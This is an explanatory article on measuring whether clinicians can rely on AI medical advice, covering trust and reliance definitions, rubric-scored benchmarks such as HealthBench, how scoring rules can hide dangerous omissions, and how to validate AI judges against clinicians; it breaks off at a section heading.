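# Clinical trust signals: measuring whether clinicians can rely on AI medical advice

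## What a clinical trust signal is and what it has to justify

A clinical trust signal is a measurable property of a medical AI system, or of one of its answers, used as evidence that clinicians can rely on it for a stated task. Examples include a score on grading criteria written by physicians and how often clinicians correct the system. The term is not established. Researchers working on the same problem write about "trust metrics", "extrinsic trust" or "appropriate reliance", and their definitions overlap but differ.

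Clinicians need such signals because they rarely have time to check an AI tool's answer in full. Suppose a family doctor asks a tool how to treat a patient with a new irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys. It recommends a drug and a dose, with four paragraphs of reasons and a list of references. To check all of this, she would have to read the references, review the patient's blood results and work out the dose herself, while the next patient waits. If she can't do that, she would want to know how often the tool is right about questions of this kind, whether her patient resembles those it was tested on, and whether anything about this particular answer should make her suspicious. She would also want to know whether patients do better when their doctors follow the tool, which is the hardest evidence to get.

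Many clinicians now use AI to answer clinical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, published in October 2026, reports how 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in the United States used OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers such questions. The platform's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and over that time the practitioners in the study submitted 270 million queries. Clinical decision making, particularly treatment and management, accounted for 51.9 per cent of queries and diagnosis for 13.9 per cent. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least able to notice a bad answer. The study covered only one product and did not look at how its use affected patients.

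### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on AI advice without fully checking it. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) uses a more general definition, in which relying on something means acting on the supposition that it will do what one needs. A person can rely on a tool without believing in it, or even without noticing that they are relying on it. Trust, in ordinary speech, is an attitude, and a clinician may feel it toward a tool she never uses. Trustworthiness is the property of a system that gives people good reason to rely on it. Clinicians may greatly trust a tool that sounds fluent and confident even if it is not very trustworthy, so a survey of how they feel about it cannot establish whether they should act on its advice.

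Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust software. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argues that people can rely on a medical AI system but cannot trust it. In his example, a burglar who plans a break-in around a homeowner's habit of leaving at nine every Monday relies on her without trusting her, while a patient who takes his worsening pain to his doctor of 15 years also trusts the doctor. Hatherley finds two explanations of this difference in the philosophy of trust. The first is that trust includes a belief about the other person's motives, such as that they mean well. The second is that trust creates an obligation, and a person who fails to meet it deserves blame. Software has no motives, and when a wrong diagnosis kills a patient, people look to blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley would therefore replace the slogan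 "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, replied that Hatherley's argument works only if one assumes from the start that trust is a relation between humans. They define trusting a medical AI as relying on it while doing little to monitor or control whatever makes it worthy of trust. Their earlier paper, *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (2019), had defined control as gathering and processing further information on whether the thing is reliable for the purpose, and had called the willingness to rely without it "simple trust". Trust in this sense doesn't require goodwill from the software. A doctor who stops opening the tool's references has begun to trust it in this way, whatever she might write on a questionnaire. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, raised three further objections to Hatherley, and at the end of 2025 Ferrario saw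 no prospect of the dispute ending.

The disagreement is partly about the word "trust", since both sides accept that these systems can be reliable and that clinicians can rely on them. Hatherley's argument is still a useful reminder that responsibility stays with people. The definition from Ferrario and colleagues is useful because it lets an observer measure trust by the checking that a clinician leaves out. Under this definition, a good trust signal gives the clinician a reason to check less.

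Hanhart and Zohar (2026) draw on both sides in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*. They argue that trust belongs with parties who can answer for themselves, such as the developer who chose the training data, the regulator who cleared the device and the hospital that bought it. In their view, the clinician should rely on, rather than trust, the output for the patient in front of her, and only as far as she has validated it. They also make the stronger claim that regulatory clearance, hospital adoption and published performance figures do not, even together, warrant reliance on an output about one patient, because the figures describe a population.

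Taken literally, this argument would also rule out prescribing drugs based on trial results, which describe populations too. Doctors do that every day, and Hanhart and Zohar themselves compare what a clinician should know about an algorithm to what a prescriber knows about a drug. Their argument does show that a population figure is useful only to the extent that the population matches the patient, and a busy clinician often has no way to judge how well it does.

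### Over-reliance and under-reliance

According to Ferrario, researchers who study how people work with AI have moved from asking how much people trust a system to asking whether they rely on it appropriately, which means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Clinicians over-rely when they follow wrong advice and under-rely when they reject right advice. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 rapid review, makes a similar distinction between attitudes, with too little trust leading people to avoid a system and too much leading them to misuse it.

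One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. According to Hanhart and Zohar, it occurs when a clinician who had been monitoring a system gives up the controls her reliance depended on.

How often doctors follow a tool's suggestions shows little about whether they rely on it too much or too little. Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, 90 right and 10 wrong, and two doctors each follow 80 and reject 20. The first rejects all 10 wrong suggestions and 10 right ones, so she under-relies 10 times and never over-relies. The second rejects 20 right suggestions and follows all 10 wrong ones, so he under-relies 20 times and over-relies 10 times.

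How well clinicians rely on AI also depends on what they can examine. Hanhart and Zohar recount fieldwork by Lebovitz and colleagues, who observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. In one department, the radiologists worked to reconcile the AI's finding with their own. In the other two, they accepted or dismissed it without scrutiny. Chest scans let radiologists scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images, whereas a single hand radiograph gave them almost no way to test an unexplained mark. The same clinician might therefore rely well on one tool and badly on another, which is a reason to doubt that good reliance depends only on temperament.

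### Why language models made the problem harder

Counting right and wrong suggestions requires a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the right answer. Older clinical software often had a good one. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator, which predicts death, postoperative complications and other outcomes from 21 facts known before the operation. Its developers built it from the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals. Those records showed whether each patient had died or had a complication, so the developers could compare every prediction with what happened.

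Where no recorded outcome exists, experts have to supply the answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, which its developers validated against the majority decision of at least seven board-certified ophthalmologists. A majority vote is weaker evidence than a recorded death because the experts bring their own disagreements and uncertainties to it, but it still gave each photograph one agreed answer.

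There is no single correct paragraph to compare a language model's reply with. Two good physicians would word the advice on the irregular heartbeat differently, warn of different side effects and perhaps choose different drugs. Abou Mrad and colleagues conclude that the reference standard for such text is clinical review, in which clinicians read the output against the source evidence and judge whether it is correct, complete and safe. If reviewers disagree about whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care, one of them has made a mistake, but both may have defensible reasons if they disagree about whether the note is complete enough. Review is also slow, and one vendor's documentation system alone drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Developers have therefore turned to AI judges, which are models that grade another system's output against stated criteria.

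Treatment advice is also harder to check than a prediction. The risk calculator estimates what will happen to a patient, and clinicians can later compare its estimates with the outcomes. A recommendation of one drug implies that the patient will do better on it than on the alternatives, but she takes only one course of treatment, so her record cannot show how she would have done on the others. People use graded quality (how good clinicians or an AI judge say an answer is) instead because they can obtain it quickly, but it remains an opinion about the answer. Similarly, accurate predictions from the calculator do not establish that surgeons who consult it lose fewer patients.

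### The form of a complete claim

A doctor who knows only that a tool scores 85 per cent cannot tell what she may leave unchecked. A complete claim includes the version of the system, the task, the patients, how far clinicians may rely on it, and the signal that justifies this reliance by passing a stated threshold. For example, a hypothetical claim might be that clinicians may follow version 4 of a tool when choosing a first antibiotic for adults with an uncomplicated bladder infection, checking only allergies and kidney function, because physicians found a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 500 of its answers to such questions.

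The version matters because developers change the underlying model, its instructions and its tools, so a score for one version may not hold for the next. The task also matters, because competence at one task is weak evidence of competence at another. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), an international panel of experts likewise tied trust to the task, defining it as giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific health care task.

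The reliability of a result depends partly on which patients are tested. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR to screen retinal photographs without a physician's review. According to Hanhart and Zohar, its main trial reported a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent (the share of diseased patients it caught) and a specificity of 90.7 per cent (the share of healthy patients it cleared), and the investigators had enriched the trial with people likely to have the disease. If both rates held everywhere, about 5.7 per cent of negative results would be wrong in a clinic where 30 per cent of patients have the disease, compared with about 1.5 per cent where 10 per cent have it. The rates themselves may also differ in new settings. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals deployed, missed 67 per cent of septic patients in an external validation that Hanhart and Zohar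 cite.

*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic trust. Intrinsic trust grows when clinicians can interpret an output and find that it agrees with their own reasoning. Extrinsic trust rests on evidence that the model performs reliably across patient groups and in real conditions. Explanations that clinicians understand may persuade them to try a system, but Kelly argues that validation should decide whether a hospital deploys it.

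Kelly then describes extrinsic trust as a contract with three promises. The reliability promise is that the system's probability estimates match what actually happens, which is called calibration. The scope and equity promise is that the developer states which patients and settings the system is for and shows that it performs consistently across subgroups. The shift and uncertainty promise is that the system shows greater uncertainty or hands over to a human when a case is unlike its training data. Kelly specifies what evidence the vendor produces for each promise. The health system's governance body and clinical safety officer check this evidence once a year and whenever the model or the patient population changes. If a promise is broken, the response ranges from recalibrating the model or excluding a subgroup from its stated scope to suspending it. The contract is a professional compact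 and does not assign legal liability.

The breach condition is the weakest part. Kelly concedes that many of the metrics have no accepted threshold, and so defines a breach as a material deviation from the performance that the hospital validated at deployment. A system that deteriorates would breach the contract, but one that was mediocre from the start and stays that way never would, so whoever approves the system still has to decide how good is good enough. Kelly also wrote mainly for models that assign cases to categories with a probability attached, and suggests only that the scheme might extend to language models later. A language model's four-paragraph answer about a heart drug does not come with a single probability that anyone could compare with outcomes. For such systems, the useful part of the scheme is naming in advance the evidence, the person who checks it and the result that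 would end the reliance.

### The candidate signals

A signal may describe a system's behaviour over many cases or a single answer. It may come from experts who grade the output, from records of what clinicians do as they work, or from the system's own report.

| Where the signal comes from | About the system | About one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Graded by experts | Average score over many test cases on a rubric, a list of written grading criteria | A physician's grade, or an AI judge's grade against physicians' criteria |
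| Left by use | Override rate, the share of suggestions that clinicians decide not to follow | A clinician's edit or rejection of the answer |
| Reported by the system | How often it declines to answer | Its stated confidence and the sources it cites |

When the doctor reads the system's answer, no physician has graded it and nobody has acted on it. Unless the product runs an AI judge first, her only signals about that answer come from the system itself, and these are the least independent kind. Better evidence exists about the system as a whole, but it comes from other doctors' patients.

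Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose a much longer inventory of 16 trust metrics, which they model on metrology, the science of measurement. They divide a clinical AI system into four layers and give each layer three metrics:

- For a core of fixed clinical rules, they would measure the share of clinical scenarios that the rules cover, the stability of the rules' outputs through updates, and the share of rule changes with a documented clinical reason.
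- For the AI assistant, they propose the share of the supplied context that bears on the question, the freshness of that context, and the share of answers that stay the same when someone rephrases the question.
- For escalation, in which cheaper models pass difficult cases to stronger models and finally to people, the metrics are the share of escalations that were really necessary, the cost per case at each tier, and the reduction in false alarms from one tier to the next.
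- For human supervision, they count the average review time per case, the override rate, and the ratio of critical cases to everything that reaches the reviewers.

The remaining four apply to the whole system: the share of outputs with a complete evidence trail, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, the share of actions that stay within the system's authority, and the stability of the key metrics over time.

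Zabolotnii and colleagues call the 16 metrics a conceptual framework for further empirical validation. They supply no thresholds and no measurements from a working system, although they want a system's authority to expand in stages based on such evidence. Several of the metrics are attractive because a hospital could compute them from its own logs. But only the confidence gap depends directly on whether the answers were right, and none of the metrics depends on what happened to the patients. A system could do well on nearly all of them while giving bad advice, as long as the advice was consistent, well documented and promptly reviewed.

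## Scoring AI advice against rubrics written by clinicians

To score a medical AI system against a rubric, evaluators choose a set of cases. Clinicians write the criteria for a good answer to each case and assign points to each one. A grader, usually an AI judge, decides which criteria each answer meets, and a formula combines the points into a score.

Suppose a nurse on a telephone advice line asks an AI tool what to tell a man with crushing chest pain. The clinicians writing the rubric might give 10 points for telling him to call emergency services and 4 points each for telling him to sit down, not drive, unlock the front door, gather his medicines and ask someone to stay with him. The grader marks each criterion as met or unmet. This works for any wording, so nobody has to write a model answer for comparison. The developer can reuse the rubric on every later version of the tool, so the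 clinicians only have to write it once.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics for grading a model's replies. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and the rubrics contain 48,562 distinct criteria. The users in the conversations include patients and clinicians. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty. Some are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make models fail.

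Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points are for things a good answer should do, and negative points are for faults such as misinformation or harmful suggestions. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the official calculation, which comes from the HealthBench paper by Arora and colleagues (2025). The score for conversation *i* is

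$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j z_{ij}\,w_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(0,\,w_{ij})}$$

where *w* is the number of points for criterion *j*, and *z* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The numerator adds up the points for every criterion met, including the negative ones, and the denominator is the most that a faultless answer could earn. Suppose the chest-pain rubric also had a criterion worth −8 for recommending a drug to which the man is allergic. An answer with the emergency instruction, one piece of advice and that drug would score (10 + 4 − 8)/30, or 20 per cent.

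The overall score is the mean of the conversation scores, and each conversation counts equally however many criteria it has. A conversation can score below zero, and the official method includes negative scores in the average, then sets the final mean to zero if it is negative. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead sets each negative score to zero before averaging. If a system scores 80 per cent on one conversation and −40 per cent on another, its mean is 20 per cent under the official method and 40 per cent under the pseudocode. The two methods differ most for systems that sometimes give dangerous answers.

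The HealthBench scores from 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI's o3 scored 60 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. In late 2026, *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) reran several medical benchmarks on eight current models. It left HealthBench out of its index because the models' scores were too close together, with a standard deviation of no more than 4 points.

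### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations based on questions that clinicians ask at work. The conversations cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote them, and the scoring involved several levels of physician review, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. About a third of the examples came from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

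GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical professionals. Physicians who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and access to the web, scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 48.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. OpenAI built both the benchmark and ChatGPT for Clinicians, and announced the result as it launched the product. The Decoder points out that it is unclear how much of the 11-point advantage over plain GPT-5.4 came from the clinical features and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. OpenAI published the benchmark and its data, so others can repeat the test.

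The InclusionMed Collaboration has since done so for newer models, though it still used GPT-5.4 as the judge. It divided the conversations into five kinds of work, and the scores for GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, ranged from 61.4 to 91.2 across them. The model's overall score must therefore be above 61. If the two teams graded alike, that is higher than the 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians.

The April result means the product's written answers met more of the weighted criteria than the physicians' did. This is some reason to expect the product to answer a difficult written question thoroughly. It does not establish that the product would look after patients better than a physician, because the test consists of written replies that nobody acted on. Physicians also seldom write replies in this form. OpenAI acknowledged this about the original HealthBench, where its models had also outscored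 physicians.

Physicians also did poorly on such checklists in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Physicians answered 285 cases, and other physicians graded each answer against 30 criteria for that case. The answers met only 34 per cent of the criteria. Either the physicians left out a great deal that mattered, or the rubrics included many things that a working doctor would not bother to write down. We can't tell which from the score alone, and the same doubt applies to the physicians' score of 43.7 on HealthBench Professional.

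The score of 59.0 is also not the percentage of answers that were right. Before the launch, physicians tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6 per cent of its responses safe and accurate, according to OpenAI. The benchmark score is much lower because the benchmark deliberately overrepresents hard questions and gives points for completeness.

Physicians can write criteria that are medically correct but measure answers badly. HealthBench Professional has 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation, so the wording of one criterion can decide much of a conversation's score. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined criteria that bundle several requirements. An answer that includes one of four listed items gets full points if the criterion requires "at least one of" them, but an answer that includes three gets nothing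 if the criterion requires "all of" them. Dixit and Hosseini split each bundle into separate criteria with equal shares of the points, then had the same AI judge regrade the same answers. Splitting the "at least one" bundles lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8.2 to 15.9 points, and splitting the "all" bundles raised them by 18.9 points. The ranking of the six models did not change, so bundling is a bigger problem for a hospital that requires a minimum score than for one that only wants to know which model is better.

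Splitting a criterion is not always an improvement. If any one of three drugs would be suitable, "at least one of" is the right instruction, and Dixit and Hosseini accept that clinicians would have to decide such cases. The researchers also had five AI judges look for missing criteria. A majority found that 89.1 per cent of conversations lacked a criterion for something the question called for, but the judges often disagreed and no clinicians checked their findings.

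### Testing a rubric before using it

In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested each rubric before they relied on it. They were evaluating Hyperscribe, which listens to a patient's visit and updates the medical record. Its developer, Canvas Medical, funded the work and employs several of the researchers. Twenty clinicians wrote the 1,646 rubrics the team used, two for each of 823 cases (736 from real visits and 87 synthetic).

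For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of the system, and picked the best and the worst. She then wrote a rubric of weighted criteria, typically about five. An AI judge used the rubric to score each of these two notes three times. The team accepted the rubric only if every score for the best note was higher than every score for the worst. If the best note scored 78, 80 and 82 and the worst scored 60, 65 and 71, the rubric would pass, but a single score of 79 for the worst note would make it fail. Of the 5,797 rubrics the clinicians wrote, 3,060 passed.

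This test shows that an AI judge can use the rubric to reproduce its author's choice between two notes, but not that the rubric scores notes of intermediate quality correctly or that a high-scoring note is safe. The test may also encourage clinicians to exaggerate small differences, because a rubric that gives two similar notes the same score fails. Some clinicians complained that they had to find distinctions that did not matter.

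The team used the accepted rubrics to compare seven versions of Hyperscribe, and the median score rose from 84 to 95 per cent. Most of the improvement came in one step, when the developers moved to newer underlying models. These scores measure how faithfully a note records the visit. Shah and colleagues did not assess the quality of clinical decisions or what happened to the patients.

They also had o3 write a rubric for each case and compared how it ranked 10 notes with how the clinicians' rubrics ranked them, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For the first four versions, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's rubric and o3's. For the last three, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician and o3.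 If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means two rubrics put 71 per cent of pairs of notes in the same order.

The model-written rubrics had caught up, but about two thirds of the change came from clinicians agreeing less with each other. As the notes improved, many scored close to 100 per cent, so their ranking depended on small differences. Shah and colleagues argue that the model's rubrics also improved, because their agreement with clinicians rose while the task became harder. They recommend using both kinds, with enough clinician-written rubrics to check the model-written ones. A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50, compared with about $0.02 for a model's.

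Clinicians reported spending a median of 18 minutes on each case. A companion paper by the same team, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), describes what was hard to turn into criteria. Treatment plans, including medication changes, follow-up visits and scan orders, came up repeatedly, and one reviewer said the rubrics for these tended to be generic. Clinicians also had trouble writing criteria for patients' emotions and for who had said what, as when a system recorded a doctor's personal anecdote as part of the patient's history.

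### Points that hide a dangerous gap

When points are added up, an answer can make up for a dangerous omission with minor advice. In the chest-pain example, the emergency instruction is worth 10 points and the five pieces of minor advice are worth 20 in total. An answer with the emergency instruction and one piece of advice scores 14/30, or 47 per cent. An answer with all five pieces of advice but no emergency instruction scores 20/30, or 67 per cent, although the man may die if the nurse follows it.

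There is some evidence that real models do well on minor criteria but poorly on those that matter most. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five deliberately difficult scenarios. The models met 80 to 90 per cent of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4 to 41.7 per cent of those essential to safety. A plain average would have hidden this problem in all five scenarios, though five are too few to show how common it is.

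Giving the emergency instruction more points would help, but it would need more than 20 to outweigh all the advice, and HealthBench allows at most 10 per criterion. Rubric writers can also add a penalty for leaving the instruction out. With a 10-point penalty, the answer without the instruction falls to 10/30, the same score as an answer that only tells the man to call emergency services.

| Scoring rule | Emergency instruction and one piece of advice | All five pieces of advice, no emergency instruction |
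|---|---|---|
| Points only | 14/30 (47%) | 20/30 (67%) |
| 10-point penalty for the omission | 14/30 (47%) | 10/30 (33%) |
| Emergency instruction mandatory | 14/30 (47%) | 0 |
| Safety reported separately | 47%, critical item met | 67%, critical item missed |

Making an item mandatory prevents an answer that fails it from making up the loss with other points. In *GAPS* (2025), another medical benchmark, any critical error sets the whole score for an answer to zero. Jiang and colleagues similarly recommend safety caps, which limit the score of an unsafe answer whatever else it contains. The drawback is that one mistake by the grader can ruin a good answer's score. Clinicians also have to decide beforehand which items are critical and list dangerous omissions as well as dangerous statements.

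Requiring a minimum number of criteria is a weaker safeguard. Zheng and colleagues give no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, and increasing credit from 10 upwards, so an answer that meets 20 scores 11/21, or 52 per cent. The 11 models they tested met between 39.6 and 52.1 per cent of criteria on average, but scored only 17.8 to 32.9 per cent under this rule. The rule penalises answers that meet a few scattered criteria, but it weights every criterion equally, so an answer could still score well without the emergency instruction.

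Evaluators can also report safety as a separate result. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures separately so that they do not disappear in an average. But its medical safety score covers only harmful statements, and other parts of the rubric cover omissions. The chest-pain answer with no emergency instruction might get full marks for safety because nothing it recommends is harmful. *IatroBench* (2026) has one scale for harm from omissions and another for dangerous statements. For each answer, its graders also mark six to eight critical actions as hits, partial hits or misses.

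Finally, evaluators can publish results by type of criterion or task. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) scores each dimension of an answer separately, and on some dimensions an omission earns nothing while an error loses half the criterion's points. Such breakdowns can reveal large differences. On HealthBench Professional, the InclusionMed Collaboration found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 61.4 on patient communication but 21.0 on safety and ethics. Among the ten highest-ranked models in its index, the median was 59.1 for assessment and diagnosis and 53.0 for planning and carrying out treatment. Treatment and management made up the largest share of clinicians' queries in the Harvard study of OpenEvidence, so an overall score may overstate performance on the questions they ask most. However, category scores are less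 precise because each category contains fewer cases. The five benchmarks in the index have only 32 tasks on patient communication in total.

### Whose cases, whose guidelines and which criteria

A score supports relying on a tool only for questions like those in the test. The InclusionMed Collaboration could identify a country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks in its five benchmarks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. The real cases for Hyperscribe came from 168 patients, and only 4.4 per cent of all the cases were high-acuity. Selecting difficult cases also changes what a score means. Zheng and colleagues removed cases on which the combined score of three models was above 50 per cent, which leaves room to measure progress but provides little evidence of how often a tool is right about routine questions.

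The criteria also reflect the guidelines their writers follow. The physicians who wrote the criteria for *ClinConsensus* drew on guidelines and local practice in China. If two countries recommend different first-choice antibiotics, advice that is correct in one would lose points under a rubric from the other. A rubric can also become wrong when a guideline changes.

Evaluators' omissions also affect what a score measures. OpenAI's HealthBench Consensus, a subset of the original benchmark, keeps only highly validated criteria. This makes the score more dependable but narrows what it covers. In the Hyperscribe study, a rubric had to clearly separate two notes, which worked against cases where the notes differed only subtly. The clinicians also struggled to write specific criteria for treatment plans, so a version of the system could score 95 per cent even if the plans in its notes were not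 tested rigorously.

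## Checking whether the grader can be believed

AI judges do most rubric grading because there are too many answers for clinicians to grade. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in health care, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which an AI judge took 22 seconds to grade a summary of a patient's records, while physicians took about 10 minutes. Shah and colleagues generated more than 216,000 scores while testing seven versions of Hyperscribe. At 10 minutes per score, clinicians would have needed 36,000 hours.

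AI judges can also be very consistent. When Shah and colleagues' judge scored a note twice with the same clinician's rubric, the median difference between the scores was zero, and 95 per cent of differences were 8 points or less.

Some AI judges agree with clinicians about as closely as clinicians agree with each other. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with human graders in medicine and science on whether answers met individual criteria. The models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight, which is similar to the agreement among human graders. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted answers to patients' questions about their surgery into four categories and agreed with the physicians'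 reference standard 93.1 per cent of the time. The judge in the Croxford study had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement.

These results are a good reason to use AI judges for well-defined tasks. But a judge's agreement with clinicians is itself a trust signal, and some researchers never check it. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 health care studies that used AI judges. Thirteen had no validation by human experts, and the others used a median of three.

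### Why agreement is not enough

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which the judge and the clinicians give the same verdict. It can be high for a useless judge if one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose clinicians read 100 AI-written notes and find 5 unsafe because they leave out an instruction to seek emergency care. Judge A passes every note. Judge B flags all 5 unsafe notes but also 5 safe ones. Both judges agree with the clinicians on 95 notes.

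The judges differ in sensitivity, which here means the share of unsafe notes that a judge flags. Judge A flags none of the 5 unsafe notes, and Judge B flags all 5. Specificity is the share of safe notes that a judge passes. Judge A passes all 95 safe notes, and Judge B passes 90 of them.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes flagged | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safe notes flagged | 0 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
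| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 100% |
| Specificity | 100% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 are attempts to correct raw agreement for chance. Both use the formula

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement, here 0.95, and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect by chance. They differ in how they estimate $p_e$.

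For kappa, $p_e$ is how often the two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random but at their usual rates. The clinicians call 5 per cent of notes unsafe and Judge A calls none unsafe, so $p_e$ = (0.05 × 0) + (0.95 × 1) = 0.95, and kappa is 0. Judge B calls 10 per cent unsafe, so $p_e$ = (0.05 × 0.10) + (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.86, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86), or about 0.64.

For AC1, $p_e = 2q(1 - q)$, where $q$ is the average of the two raters' rates of unsafe verdicts. With Judge A, $q$ is 0.025 and $p_e$ is about 0.049, so AC1 is (0.95 − 0.049)/(1 − 0.049), or about 0.95. With Judge B, $q$ is 0.075 and $p_e$ is about 0.139, so AC1 is about 0.94. In this example, AC1 is slightly higher for the judge that misses every unsafe note, although statisticians often prefer AC1 to kappa when one verdict is rare, because kappa can then be low even though the raters almost always agree.

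Kappa ranks the judges correctly here, but it doesn't distinguish missed failures from false alarms. Suppose 10 of the 100 notes are unsafe, and a third judge flags 5 of them and no safe notes. Its kappa is also 0.64, but it has missed half of the unsafe notes. Evaluators therefore need to report the share of failures that the judge missed.

Evaluators also need enough unsafe notes to estimate how often a grader misses them. Judge B caught all five, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity goes down to about 57 per cent, so it might miss four in ten unsafe notes in the long run. Evaluators can add more unsafe notes to the test, but should report those results separately from the results for a random sample. In the random sample, half of Judge B's flags are false alarms, and that share would fall if unsafe notes were more common.

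Checking a grader requires knowing what share of the inaccurate answers it missed, but published miss rates sometimes divide by all answers instead. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a judge agreed with three radiologists at an AC1 of 0.88 to 0.89 and had a "critical miss rate" of 0.17 per cent. That rate is 2 misses out of all 1,200 answers, including the accurate ones. If only 10 of the answers were inaccurate, the judge would have missed 20 per cent of them.

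Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a more worrying case from Gershon and colleagues (2026), who evaluated a decision-support system for children's care. The AI judges agreed with physicians when they rated safety on a graded scale, but when asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89 to 100 per cent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, a sensitivity of 11 per cent at best. Panels of different models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did. The judges also agreed with one another more than with physicians, so a panel may agree unanimously and still be wrong.

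### When clinicians disagree with each other

A judge that agrees with clinicians on 80 per cent of cases is doing poorly if clinicians agree with each other on 95 per cent, but about as well as one could hope if they agree with each other on 80 per cent. To measure how often clinicians agree, evaluators need what Abou Mrad and colleagues call a matched baseline. Several clinicians apply the judge's rubric to the same cases, without seeing the judge's scores or one another's ratings. The evaluators decide beforehand how to resolve disagreements, and keep the original ratings.

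Clinicians sometimes agree very little about which of an AI grader's findings matter. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit by Misrai and colleagues in which an AI auditor flagged possible problems in 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists read the same transcripts, applied the same guidelines and judged which flags were meaningful. Their agreement was slight to fair, which usually means a kappa between 0 and 0.4. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgment was the reference standard.

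Evaluators should handle a disagreement between clinicians differently depending on whether it reflects an error or a defensible difference of opinion. If clinicians disagree about whether a note includes the emergency instruction, evaluators can recheck the note and then measure the judge's sensitivity against the confirmed answer. If clinicians disagree about whether the note is complete enough, forcing a majority vote would hide that difference, so evaluators can show at most that the judge's ratings fall within the range of the clinicians' ratings.

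Evaluators should sort the criteria into these two kinds before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer could excuse its judge's mistakes as defensible differences. Some criteria will be hard to sort. Omitting a drug allergy looks like a plain error, for example, but a clinician might reasonably leave the allergy out of a short note if the patient's record already lists it.

### Judges often fail to notice what is missing

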